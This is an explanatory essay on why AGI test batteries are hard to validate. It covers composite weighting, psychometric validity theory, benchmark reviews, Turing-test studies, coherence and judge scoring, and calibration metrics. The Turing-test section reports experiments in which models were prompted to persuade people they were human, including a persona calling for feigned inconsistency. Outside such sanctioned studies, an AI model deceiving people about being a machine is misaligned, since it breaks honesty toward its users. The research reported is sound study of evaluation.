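# Why behavioural test batteries for claimed artificial general intelligence are hard to validate

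## What it takes to validate a test of general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad abilities at roughly human level, but there is no agreed definition. At first the term covered any task a person could do, including physical ones such as making a cup of coffee. *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (Science News, 2025) reports that when robotics fell behind, most of the field narrowed the term to tasks a person could do at a computer, and more recently to the "economically valuable" ones among them. Disputes over whether a given system is AGI are therefore partly about the definition and partly about measurement, because anyone who makes the claim needs evidence for it.

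The evidence for a claim of artificial general intelligence is often a behavioural test battery, a set of tests given together that each sample a different ability. "Behavioural" means that the tests measure only what the system does, not its internal workings. Each area of ability with its own score is called a domain. Many evaluators combine the domain scores into a single composite score, which they treat as a measure of general intelligence. General intelligence is what psychologists call a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly and that testers infer from performance.

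A few lines of arithmetic are enough to compute the composite, but not to show that it measures general intelligence. Psychologists have argued for about seventy years over how to show this for tests given to people.

### From answers to one number

An evaluator who builds a composite first chooses the domains, then the tasks within each. For calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, the tasks might be several hundred factual questions, each answered with a percentage of confidence. Next comes grading, by comparison with an answer key, by human raters or by another language model acting as judge. The raw results arrive in different units (a share of correct answers, a rating from one to five, a gap between confidence and accuracy), so the evaluator rescales them to a common range, usually 0 to 100. Last, the evaluator gives each domain a weight and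 adds up:

composite = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where each s is a domain score, each w is its weight, and the weights sum to 1.

Take two invented systems and three domains: dialogue coherence (whether replies hang together over a conversation), calibration and ethical reasoning.

| | Dialogue coherence | Calibration | Ethical reasoning | Total, equal weights | Total, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
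| System A | 95 | 40 | 75 | 70 | 80 |
| System B | 70 | 80 | 70 | 73.3 | 72 |

B is ahead when the three domains are weighted equally, but giving dialogue coherence three-fifths of the weight puts A ahead by a larger margin, with no change in either system's answers. If the other two domains split the remaining weight evenly, A overtakes B once dialogue coherence carries more than about 41% of the total. The evaluator can't determine from the answers whether the right weight is above or below 41%.

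Rescaling can have the same effect and is easier to overlook. Suppose the calibration scores are based on the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which is 30 percentage points for A and 10 for B. If a gap of 50 points scores zero, A and B get the 40 and 80 in the table. If the zero is set at a gap of 100 points instead, the same answers score 70 and 90. The equally weighted totals then become 80 for A and 76.7 for B, so A wins even though the weights haven't changed. The underlying question is whether the domains are commensurable, meaning that a point gained in one means as much as a point gained in another.

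A sum also lets a high score in one domain offset a low score in another, a property that measurement specialists call compensability. A's 95 for dialogue coherence offsets its 40 in calibration. An evaluator who required at least 50 in every domain would fail A whatever the weights. Other averaging rules let high scores offset low ones only partly.

### Validity as a judgment about a reading

In the early twentieth century, testers usually checked a test by correlating its scores with something they cared about. An employer might use a block-arranging test only because its scores predict good work, and for that purpose the correlation is enough. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) dealt with the harder situation in which no outside criterion or defined set of test content fully captures the quality being tested.

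Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. That figure is enough if X is only meant to predict sweating. But if someone interprets X as a measure of proneness to anxiety, the figure is not enough, because X might instead measure academic ambition. The investigator therefore collects more data and finds that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible, which is evidence against the ambition interpretation. Support for the anxiety interpretation comes from the whole pattern of relations that a theory of anxiety predicts, which Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network.

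Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, defines validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it. Validity is a property of the interpretation, so the same set of scores can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another. The two main problems are construct underrepresentation, where a test is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct, and construct-irrelevant variance, where a test picks up something extraneous, as when a science exam penalises slow readers.

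Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, treats validation as checking an argument. The argument for an AGI score runs from the answers to a grade, then to expected performance on all tasks of that kind, then to abilities outside the test, and finally to a decision, such as announcing AGI or giving the system a piece of work. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies Kane's approach to AI and quotes its central warning: "A chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link". Reynolds adds that the steps may not connect. A developer may test a base model while a firm uses a product with search tools and human review, and sound studies of each do not form a single argument. Legal-research vendors advertised their tools as free of hallucinations because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

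Philosophers disagree about how much more a validator must show. Denny Borsboom requires that the attribute exist and cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers this too demanding for language models, in which researchers have so far traced mostly narrow mechanisms. Freiesleben also thinks Messick and Kane say too little about what the construct is, and returns to Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network. Reynolds replies that one can check whether a result carries over to new work without first settling what "reasoning" means. That seems right for a firm deciding whether to use a product, but it doesn't help an evaluator who interprets a composite score as general intelligence, because that interpretation depends on what the construct means.

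### The evidence an AGI score would need

Messick distinguishes evidence about a test's content, the processes behind the answers, the internal structure of the scores, their relations with outside measures, and the consequences of using them. No single kind is enough, and a validator who lacks one must argue that the others make up for it.

Content evidence for an AGI score would need a written definition of general intelligence, an explanation of how the list of domains follows from it, and a reason for every omission. The three-domain battery above does not test memory, perception or the learning of new skills, so a total of 100 on it could not be interpreted as general intelligence, however good each test was. Freiesleben advises drawing the network of abilities before writing any test, and starting from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, a model of human cognition that arranges narrow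 abilities under broad ones and a general factor. This keeps words such as "reasoning" close to their ordinary meanings. Freiesleben grants that the theory describes human minds and that the network may need redrawing for language models.

Evidence about response processes concerns how the system got its answers. Messick gives the example of a reading test whose passage some candidates already know well, so their scores overstate how well they read. Language models face this problem on a large scale because their training data may include the test itself, which is known as contamination. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites several studies in which paraphrasing, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically. Evidence for an AGI score would include results on new and reworded questions, and records of the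 steps the system took on longer tasks. It would also cover how graders judge answers, because a judge who rewards long replies in a test of dialogue coherence is measuring length rather than coherence.

Internal structure is how the domain scores relate to one another, and to assess it the evaluator has to commit to a view of the construct. If general intelligence is one underlying ability that shows up in every domain, the domain scores should rise and fall together across systems, which is the pattern behind the idea of a general factor. Freiesleben gives the example of a model with very high reasoning and very low working memory, a combination that conflicts with CHC theory and throws doubt on either the tests or the theory. Alternatively, the evaluator can treat the composite as a checklist, whose domains need not correlate. The Apgar score for newborn babies works this way, adding up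 five signs that include heart rate and breathing. But then the list and the weights define the construct, and the evaluator must defend them on other grounds, for instance by showing that the total predicts something important.

Relations with outside measures are the best studied of the five for AI. A measure should agree with other measures of the same thing and agree less with measures of different things. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks (standard test sets with a scoring rule), dropped eight benchmarks because of saturation or formatting problems, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agreed with each other about as well as benchmarks within each group did. Ethics and bias benchmarks agreed more with capability benchmarks than with others of their own kind. Score format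 mattered more than the concept being tested. In a regression on the similarity of rankings, a shared score format had a coefficient of 0.275 and a shared concept 0.138. When the formats were grouped into just two categories, grading by a language model and everything else, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer had a positive effect.

In one item from BBQ, a widely reported bias test, models read that Maria and John often go to the gym and must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model may pick John, but so may a model that reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. An AGI battery that used such a test for its ethics domain would count reasoning twice. If the same model judged every domain, the domain scores might agree because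 they share a judge. Desai and colleagues caution that the weak agreement they found among safety benchmarks may mean that "bias" or "refusal" covers several different things, and that their comparison does not remove a general dimension of ability that could raise scores everywhere.

Researchers can also check a battery's scores against real-world outcomes. David Rein of the evaluation group METR told Science News in 2025 that companies' benchmark results "do not tell us much about capabilities in the real world", though they help in comparing models. For a composite score to support a claim of AGI, it would have to predict success at kinds of work the battery did not sample, preferably better than any single domain score does.

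Consequences are the most disputed kind of evidence, since some specialists want to exclude them from validity altogether. Under Messick's rule, a bad outcome counts against an interpretation of a score when it stems from a flaw in the measurement. If a hospital bought system A because of its total of 80, and staff then trusted its confident wrong answers, the harm would be evidence against interpreting the total as general competence, because the total did not show the calibration score of 40. If a system can do a job and people lose work because of it, the harm may be greater, but it is a problem for social policy and does not change what the score means.

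### Reliability

Reliability is how consistent a score is when someone repeats the test or another person grades it. Messick relates it to the sampling of tasks, occasions and raters. Suppose each domain score in the example has a standard error of 3 points, independent of the others. The standard error of the difference between the two totals is 3 × √(2 × the sum of the squared weights). With equal weights, that is about 2.4 points, so B's lead of 3.3 could easily be noise. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, it is about 2.8 points, and A's lead of 8 is much larger than the standard error.

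A's lead is the more reliable of the two results, but that is no reason to prefer the weights that produced it. A program that scored dialogue coherence by counting words would give the same dialogue the same score every time, so it would be perfectly reliable without measuring coherence. Validity still requires reliability, because a score that is mostly noise cannot support any interpretation.

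Kearns treats contamination, leaderboard gaming and answer-key errors all as threats to the reliability of benchmarks, and suggests that many separate measurements should improve the estimate of an ability even when each is flawed. In the narrower sense of reliability used here, a contaminated test can be entirely reliable, because it can inflate the score by the same amount on each run. Averaging over many tests reduces errors that are independent of one another, but it does much less to correct the inflated scores of a model that has seen most of the tests.

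### The missing reference case

A thermometer maker can check a new instrument by putting it in melting ice, then in boiling water at sea level, and comparing the readings with the accepted temperatures. Evaluators can't check an AGI test battery this way, because they have no AI system that is known, independently of the tests, to have AGI and so should score high. Desai and colleagues observe a similar problem with individual benchmarks: few, if any, have been validated, which means that a new benchmark's agreement with an old one may be agreement between two bad measures.

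Thermometers once lacked a standard as well. Cronbach and Meehl describe how they came to be trusted over the sense of touch, on which the idea of temperature was first based. People found that a column of mercury expanded when things felt hotter, that observers agreed more about the mercury than about what they felt, and that samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading. Kinetic theory eventually explained why, and touch became less important. Alfred Binet's intelligence test followed a similar course. It survived at first because children's scores tended to match their teachers' judgments. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 but three teachers complained about the child's ability, a psychologist would trust the test and examine the teachers' judgments.

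So the lack of a reference case does not permanently rule out an AGI score. But both histories began with rough agreement about clear cases, and for AGI even rough agreement is scarce. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done far better than earlier models on ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Some researchers saw this as a breakthrough towards AGI, but the computer scientist Ben Recht told Science News, "There's nothing about ARC that's general."

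People are the only available reference for general intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl describe checking a test against groups already known to differ. For example, a scale of attitudes to the church should separate churchgoers from others, and failure to do so would be strong evidence against it. Similarly, an AGI battery should place ordinary adults above a chess program, and its validity would be in serious doubt if it did not. Passing this check would still provide little evidence of where, among the systems in between, AGI begins. Any comparison with people also assumes that the test measures the same thing in people and machines, a condition called measurement invariance.

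### How published benchmarks measure up

Psychologists and educators share guidelines for testing, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations have published together since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards* page. The science of evaluating language models is younger and still needs shared standards, according to *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 445 benchmarks to see how well their creators had dealt with validity.

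The team started with 46,114 papers from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened those down to 522. In an earlier trial on 50 hand-labelled papers, the model had scored 84% on F1, a measure that penalises both wrongful inclusions and misses. Twenty-nine specialists then read the 522 papers, kept 445, and answered the same questions about each: what ability it was meant to measure, which tasks stood in for that ability, how the scoring worked, and what its authors concluded.

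About 78% of the papers defined the ability they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. About 61% treated the ability as a composite of several parts, much as an AGI battery does. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of cases, all the items came from datasets that were easy to get, and in another 27% some of them did. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so most readers could not have made even the rough noise calculation for systems A and B. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 32.4% gave a human baseline.

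Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark creators should define the ability and score its parts separately, control for other skills such as obeying a strict output format, and sample items that represent the whole task. They should also acknowledge the limits of reused data, test for contamination and hold some items back, report uncertainty, analyse errors, and argue openly for the benchmark's validity.

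The percentages call for some caution. On 46 papers that got a second full reading, agreement between the readings was moderate, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which can include AGI batteries.

The team used GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, as a worked example. They judged it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, though contamination had probably contributed to the rise in scores over time. They were less satisfied with treating it as a measure of "logical reasoning". GSM8K's creators had attributed the difficulty to reading comprehension as well as logic, and no one had measured how much each contributed.

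## Conversation tests and dialogue coherence

A conversation has no answer key, so scoring one requires a judge. In the Turing test, the oldest conversation test for machines, the judge has to work out which of two partners is the machine. In a coherence test, the judge rates how well the replies fit together.

### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. The interrogator can raise almost any subject, and Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. The sample answer to the sum comes after a thirty-second pause and is wrong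 by 100.

Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this forecast was separate from the test itself, though many people have since treated 70% as the pass mark. Researchers now usually pass a machine if interrogators do no better than chance.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, by the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2025), reports the first controlled three-party test in which language models met that standard. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a longer game. The original experiments had 126 undergraduates and 158 participants from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and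 four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was human and gave a reason.

The researchers tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B with two prompts each. In the short prompt, they instructed the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules of the game and some recent news. In the persona prompt, they also had it play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and GPT-4o with the short prompt. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human across the 1,023 games.

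| System | Prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Short | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Short | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Short | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine passes when the researchers fail to find a difference between it and a person, so a small sample or inattentive judges make passing easier. ELIZA is a check on inattention, because interrogators who were guessing would have chosen it half the time. GPT-4.5's pass with the persona doesn't depend on a null result, since interrogators in both groups chose it significantly more often than the real person. LLaMa's 45% among undergraduates is weaker evidence, because with only 108 games it is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 55%.

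For the longer game, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 more people through Prolific and ran 396 fifteen-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they replaced it with GPT-5. Interrogators chose GPT-5 with the persona prompt as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa with the persona prompt 56% of the time, and ELIZA 17% of the time.

Results from other groups are mixed. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) preregistered a prediction that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail in Finnish, which has much less training data than English. It passed, with 17 of 36 judges choosing correctly, 16 choosing wrongly and 3 undecided. But with so few judges, the true accuracy could have been as high as about two in three, and the experiment had no weak program like ELIZA as a check. In the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people told machines from humans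 72% of the time. The machines' messages were on average more than three times as long as people's, whereas the Finnish researchers had instructed their model to match the length of the human's answer. That may explain some of the difference, though the experiments differed in other ways too.

### A score for a model and its instructions

GPT-4.5's score rose from 36% to 73% when Jones and Bergen changed only its prompt. Each score therefore reflects the combination of model and prompt, much as other AI scores depend on the harness, the software around a model during a test. They chose the persona prompt, which produced the 73%, after trying five prompts on seven models, so the higher score describes one of the best pairings they found.

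They argue that this does not undermine the pass, because every program, including ELIZA, needs instructions of some kind, and a developer could train the persona into the model instead of prompting for it. That seems right if the question is whether a machine can pass. It gives less support for reading the score as a measure of general ability, because working out how to behave in an unfamiliar situation is arguably part of general intelligence. Bergen made a similar point in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, suggesting that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what appearing human requires.

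The Finnish experiment suggests that the gap has since narrowed. Segersven and Henttonen still had to ask for a prompt, but the model wrote it from their description of the experiment. The prompt described a Finn between 18 and 35 who chats casually and is used to typing quickly on a phone, and this was the persona that passed.

A result for one model and prompt is also hard to generalise to another system. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a list of proposed tests of general intelligence, and gives "Prior GPT evidence" as its entry for the imitation game. If changing the prompt can double a model's score, results from earlier GPT models are weak evidence about Astra.

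### Passing for human

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reason they most often gave for their choices was linguistic style. One of the more reliable signs of a human was ignorance of something "any AI should know". Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, recalls that in the Loebner Prize, an earlier Turing test competition, programs needed to simulate typing errors to fool the judges.

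Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures humanlikeness, meaning how much a witness resembles the judge's idea of a human and differs from their idea of a machine. Those ideas can be out of date. Finnish judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 rounds and were right in 2. Some American judges who took ELIZA for a human did so because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

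A machine can therefore pass without writing as people do. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed more than 3,800 participants pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a GPT model. On a scale where zero means guessing, participants scored 1.36 at picking out GPT-4's answer and 0.77 at picking out GPT-5's. When asked to pick out the person's answer instead, they scored 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against GPT-5. Yet a simple statistical model using features such as length, typos and punctuation still separated GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 98.3% for GPT-4's. The differences had shrunk slightly, but most of the change was in how well people could find them.

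For an AGI battery, a Turing test result is a poor substitute for a coherence score, and the two can conflict. The prompt that ChatGPT wrote for the Finnish test calls for occasional inconsistency, forgotten details and small changes of opinion, all of which should lower a coherence score. Judges in that test relied on earlier parts of the conversation in only 9 of 178 rounds. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, the median conversation had eight messages, or about four replies from each witness, so witnesses had little earlier material to forget or contradict.

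### Scoring coherence

A system is coherent over a conversation if it doesn't contradict itself, its replies are relevant to what the other person just said, and it remembers earlier turns. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy at the start of a chat about holiday plans, and ten replies later the system recommends a satay restaurant. The recommendation is fluent, relevant to the question and consistent with everything the system has claimed, so a rater will mark it down only if they remember the allergy.

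Human raters usually score a transcript, for example from one to five, using written descriptions of each level. They can judge fluency from any sentence, but to find a contradiction they must compare two sentences that may be pages apart. Tired or hurried raters therefore tend to reward good prose. Careful readers also differ. When Segersven and Henttonen independently labelled how judges had reached their decisions, a simpler task than rating coherence, they disagreed on 39% of the rounds.

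Many evaluators prefer to show raters two replies or two conversations and ask which is better. Raters then don't have to decide what separates a three from a four on a rating scale, but the result is only a ranking. The better of two incoherent conversations still wins, and a rater may choose one because it is longer, friendlier or better laid out. A system's win rate also depends on which other systems it is compared with. To use it in a composite score, the evaluator has to decide what score from 0 to 100 to assign to a 70% win rate against a particular set of systems.

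Whichever method the evaluator uses, the score means little unless the length of the conversation is also reported. If each reply had an independent 2% chance of contradicting something earlier, about 92% of four-reply conversations would be free of contradictions, but only 80% of those with eleven replies and 36% of those with fifty. In practice the chance probably rises as a conversation goes on, because there is more to contradict. Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute conversations had a median of 22 messages, about eleven replies from each witness, and the number of messages had no effect on how often interrogators correctly identified the human. This may be because the models stayed coherent for that long, or because the interrogators weren't checking for contradictions.

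### Models as judges

Reading long transcripts is slow and expensive, so evaluators often give the job to another language model, telling it what to look for and asking for a score or a preference. Its judgments of coherence are hard to check because there is no agreed right answer. Model judges can be checked more easily when the task is to identify which speaker is a machine, and their record on that task is uneven.

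In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine models listened to spoken dialogues and classified them as human or machine. Their average accuracy was 45%, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%, compared with 73% for people. Several models labelled almost everything human. The AI examiners in the *Turing Hotel* group chats also did worse than people. But Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5 did better than people, scoring above 2 on the scale where they had scored 0.77 and 0.27. GPT-5 was comparing its own writing with a person's, and being good at that may not make it a better judge of coherence. A judge that can recognise its own style may also favour it.

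Zhao and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a judge, and it tended to choose the longer of two answers whether it was asked to pick out the machine's or the human's. GPT-4's answers were typically longer than people's, so it did worse than guessing when asked to pick the human's. It also tended to choose whichever answer came first. An evaluator can correct for order bias by presenting each pair in both orders, but length bias is harder to correct because a longer reply is sometimes the better one.

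GPT-5 made these errors much less often, but its explanations only partly matched the features that predicted its choices. A model judge's written reason for a low coherence score is therefore weak evidence of what produced the score. Judges also differ so much between generations that an evaluator who replaces the judge may have to rescore every older system before comparing totals.

Developers of model judges usually defend them by showing that they agree with human raters. This agreement is reassuring only if the humans were rating coherence. People in Zhao and colleagues' first experiments also relied heavily on length, and although they happened to be right to do so, a model trained or chosen to match such raters would rely on length too. A more direct check, which works equally well on human raters, is to alter the transcripts. The score should fall if an evaluator plants a contradiction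 in the twelfth reply, and it should not rise if the evaluator pads the replies without changing their meaning.

### Block's lookup machine

Even a perfect judge of coherence would see only the replies, and in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) the philosopher Ned Block argued that replies alone are never enough to establish intelligence. Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. This version of the view leaves out the interrogator, whom Block considered too easy to fool, and he cited ELIZA as an example.

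Block imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, then keep those in which one side's replies are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. It repeats this after each new sentence, matching the whole conversation so far, until the hour ends. Its replies would all be sensible, yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. Similarly, someone can play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other.

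Block argues that the machine refutes any definition of intelligence as a capacity for sensible replies, even if nobody could build it. He estimates that it would have to store around 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. But his argument only requires that a machine with this capacity and no intelligence be conceivable.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, works out how long a test such a machine could pass under the laws of physics. Ordinary speech carries about 16.7 bits of information per second (200 words a minute at 5 bits a word). A machine with a reply stored for every possible conversation of t seconds therefore needs room for roughly 2^(16.7t) entries, which gives

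t = log₂(αr³) / 16.7

where r is the radius of the store and α is the amount of information that fits in a unit of space, with the constant for a sphere's volume included. Shieber is generous about α, allowing one bit in every Planck volume, a region about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. A store the size of the universe would then last 36.6 seconds. But a signal has to cross the store before the machine can answer, which rules out very large stores and reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. A stricter physical limit on storage reduces it to 18. With a radius of one mile and a terabit in each cubic centimetre, the machine would last less than six seconds. Better engineering hardly helps, because each extra second of conversation multiplies the storage needed by about 100,000.

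Block's and Shieber's arguments can both be right. Block shows that "intelligence" doesn't mean sensible conversation, so no score on a conversation test could establish intelligence by definition. But if a system holds up under five minutes of free questioning, Shieber's argument shows that it can't be looking up complete conversations and must be producing its replies from something far more compact. The replies are then evidence about the process that produced them, although they don't identify it. Block also suggests a smaller machine, with a modest store of conversations and some of ELIZA's tricks, which might do as well as real people, who get bored and misread things. Shieber's limit on storage doesn't rule out this machine, because it doesn't store every conversation. Longer tests give some protection against such tricks. Interrogators recruited through Prolific chose ELIZA as the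 human in 27% of the five-minute games and 17% of the fifteen-minute ones.

The physical limit also depends on the interrogator being free to say anything. Ng contrasts this freedom with fixed test sets, which AI teams end up tuning their models to, at least indirectly. If a coherence test consists of 500 published user messages that stay the same whatever the system replies, Block's machine needs only 500 stored replies, which would fit on a phone.

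## Calibration tests

A calibration test is easier to grade than a conversation test because it has an answer key. But the evaluator still has to combine the gaps between confidence and accuracy into a single number, and one common method gives a perfect score to confidence ratings that carry no information.

### Confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) reports a calibration error beside each model's accuracy. Each model is prompted to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Another model, o3-mini, then checks the answer against the key and records the confidence, or 100% if none is given.

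To get the error, a program sorts the answers by confidence and cuts them into groups of equal size. In each group it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, then combines the gaps as a root mean square (RMS):

RMS calibration error = √( Σ (n_g / N) × (accuracy_g − confidence_g)² )

where n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0, and the worst possible score is 100 when the gaps are in percentage points.

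The table gives some of the 2025 results, followed by later ones. The later results come from the version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), and from Scale AI's February 2026 figures, which the wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces.

| Published | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 |
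| 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 |
| 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | 83 |
| 2025 | o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 80 |
| January 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 |

By autumn 2026, the top entry on Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. The next two entries had almost the same accuracy as each other, at 46.50% and 46.44%, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51. Calibration error clearly measures something that accuracy doesn't, though it is harder to say what.

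### Two ways to score the same answers

Most researchers use expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps without squaring them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard definition:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

The main alternative is the Brier score, the mean squared error of the stated probabilities:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

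where p_i is the confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both.

Suppose a system gets 50 of 100 answers right. It could state 50% confidence in every answer. Or it could state 90% confidence in 50 of the answers, of which 42 are right, and 10% confidence in the other 50, of which 8 are right.

| | 50% every time | 90% on half, 10% on half |
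|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.06 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.138 |
| Domain score, 100 × (1 − ECE) | 100 | 94 |
| Domain score, 100 × (1 − Brier) | 75 | 86.2 |

Anyone relying on the system would prefer the second set of confidences, which shows which half of the answers to check. Yet a composite that awards 100 × (1 − ECE) ranks the uninformative set first, 100 to 94. The Brier score puts them the other way round, and splitting it into parts shows why:

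Brier = a(1 − a) − separation + miscalibration

Here a is the overall accuracy, separation is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and a, and miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and its confidence. For the second set, the formula gives 0.25 − 0.1156 + 0.0036. ECE reflects only miscalibration, which is by far the smallest of the three terms.

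The Brier score mixes accuracy with calibration, which is partly why *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports it alongside expected calibration error (ECE). A system that gets 90 of 100 answers right and always states 90% confidence has a Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better, even though its confidence doesn't help identify the ten mistakes. An AGI battery that already tests knowledge would count some of that knowledge twice if it also used the Brier score.

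*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the Brier score to test 15 leading models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models had reasonable accuracy but scored worse than a baseline of random answers given with suitably low confidence.

A third option, AUROC, measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for the flat confidences in the example and 0.84 for the informative ones. AUROC depends only on the ranking of the confidences, not their size, so a system that assigned 99% to its right answers and 98% to its wrong ones would score a perfect 1.

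### Question difficulty

A model that assigns 95% confidence to every answer has a calibration error of 5 percentage points on a test where it gets 90% right, and 90 points on a test where it gets 5% right. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns about the first case, in which uniformly high confidence produces a deceptively low error because the questions are easy.

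The same arithmetic applies to the HLE results. GPT-4o's calibration error of 89 at 2.7% accuracy is what a model would get by stating about 92% confidence on every answer. At the accuracy of the autumn 2026 leader, the same constant confidence would give an error of about 37, close to the leader's actual 39. Its apparent improvement in calibration over GPT-4o could therefore come entirely from knowing more answers. This does not explain the second-placed model's error of 20, since constant 92% confidence would have given it an error of about 45.

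HLE also selected questions that leading models got wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated model looks overconfident on such questions. If it answered 100 questions with 80% confidence and only the ones it missed were kept, the test would contain 20 questions that it had answered with 80% confidence and got wrong. Four of the eight models in the 2025 results had been used to screen questions, and their calibration errors average 86, against 80.5 for the other four. This gap is consistent with the selection effect, but the other four were also more accurate, and two of them took only the text questions.

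Calibration scores also depend on the answer key. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. When the key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right answer gets a larger calibration error.

### Grouping

Changing only how confidences are grouped can change a model's calibration score. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), one model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.133 with five groups of equal width and 0.156 with twenty. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found relative differences of up to about 13% between ten groups and twenty for GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Models tend to give the same few confidence values, such as 95 and 100, so a small shift in a group boundary can move many answers into a different group.

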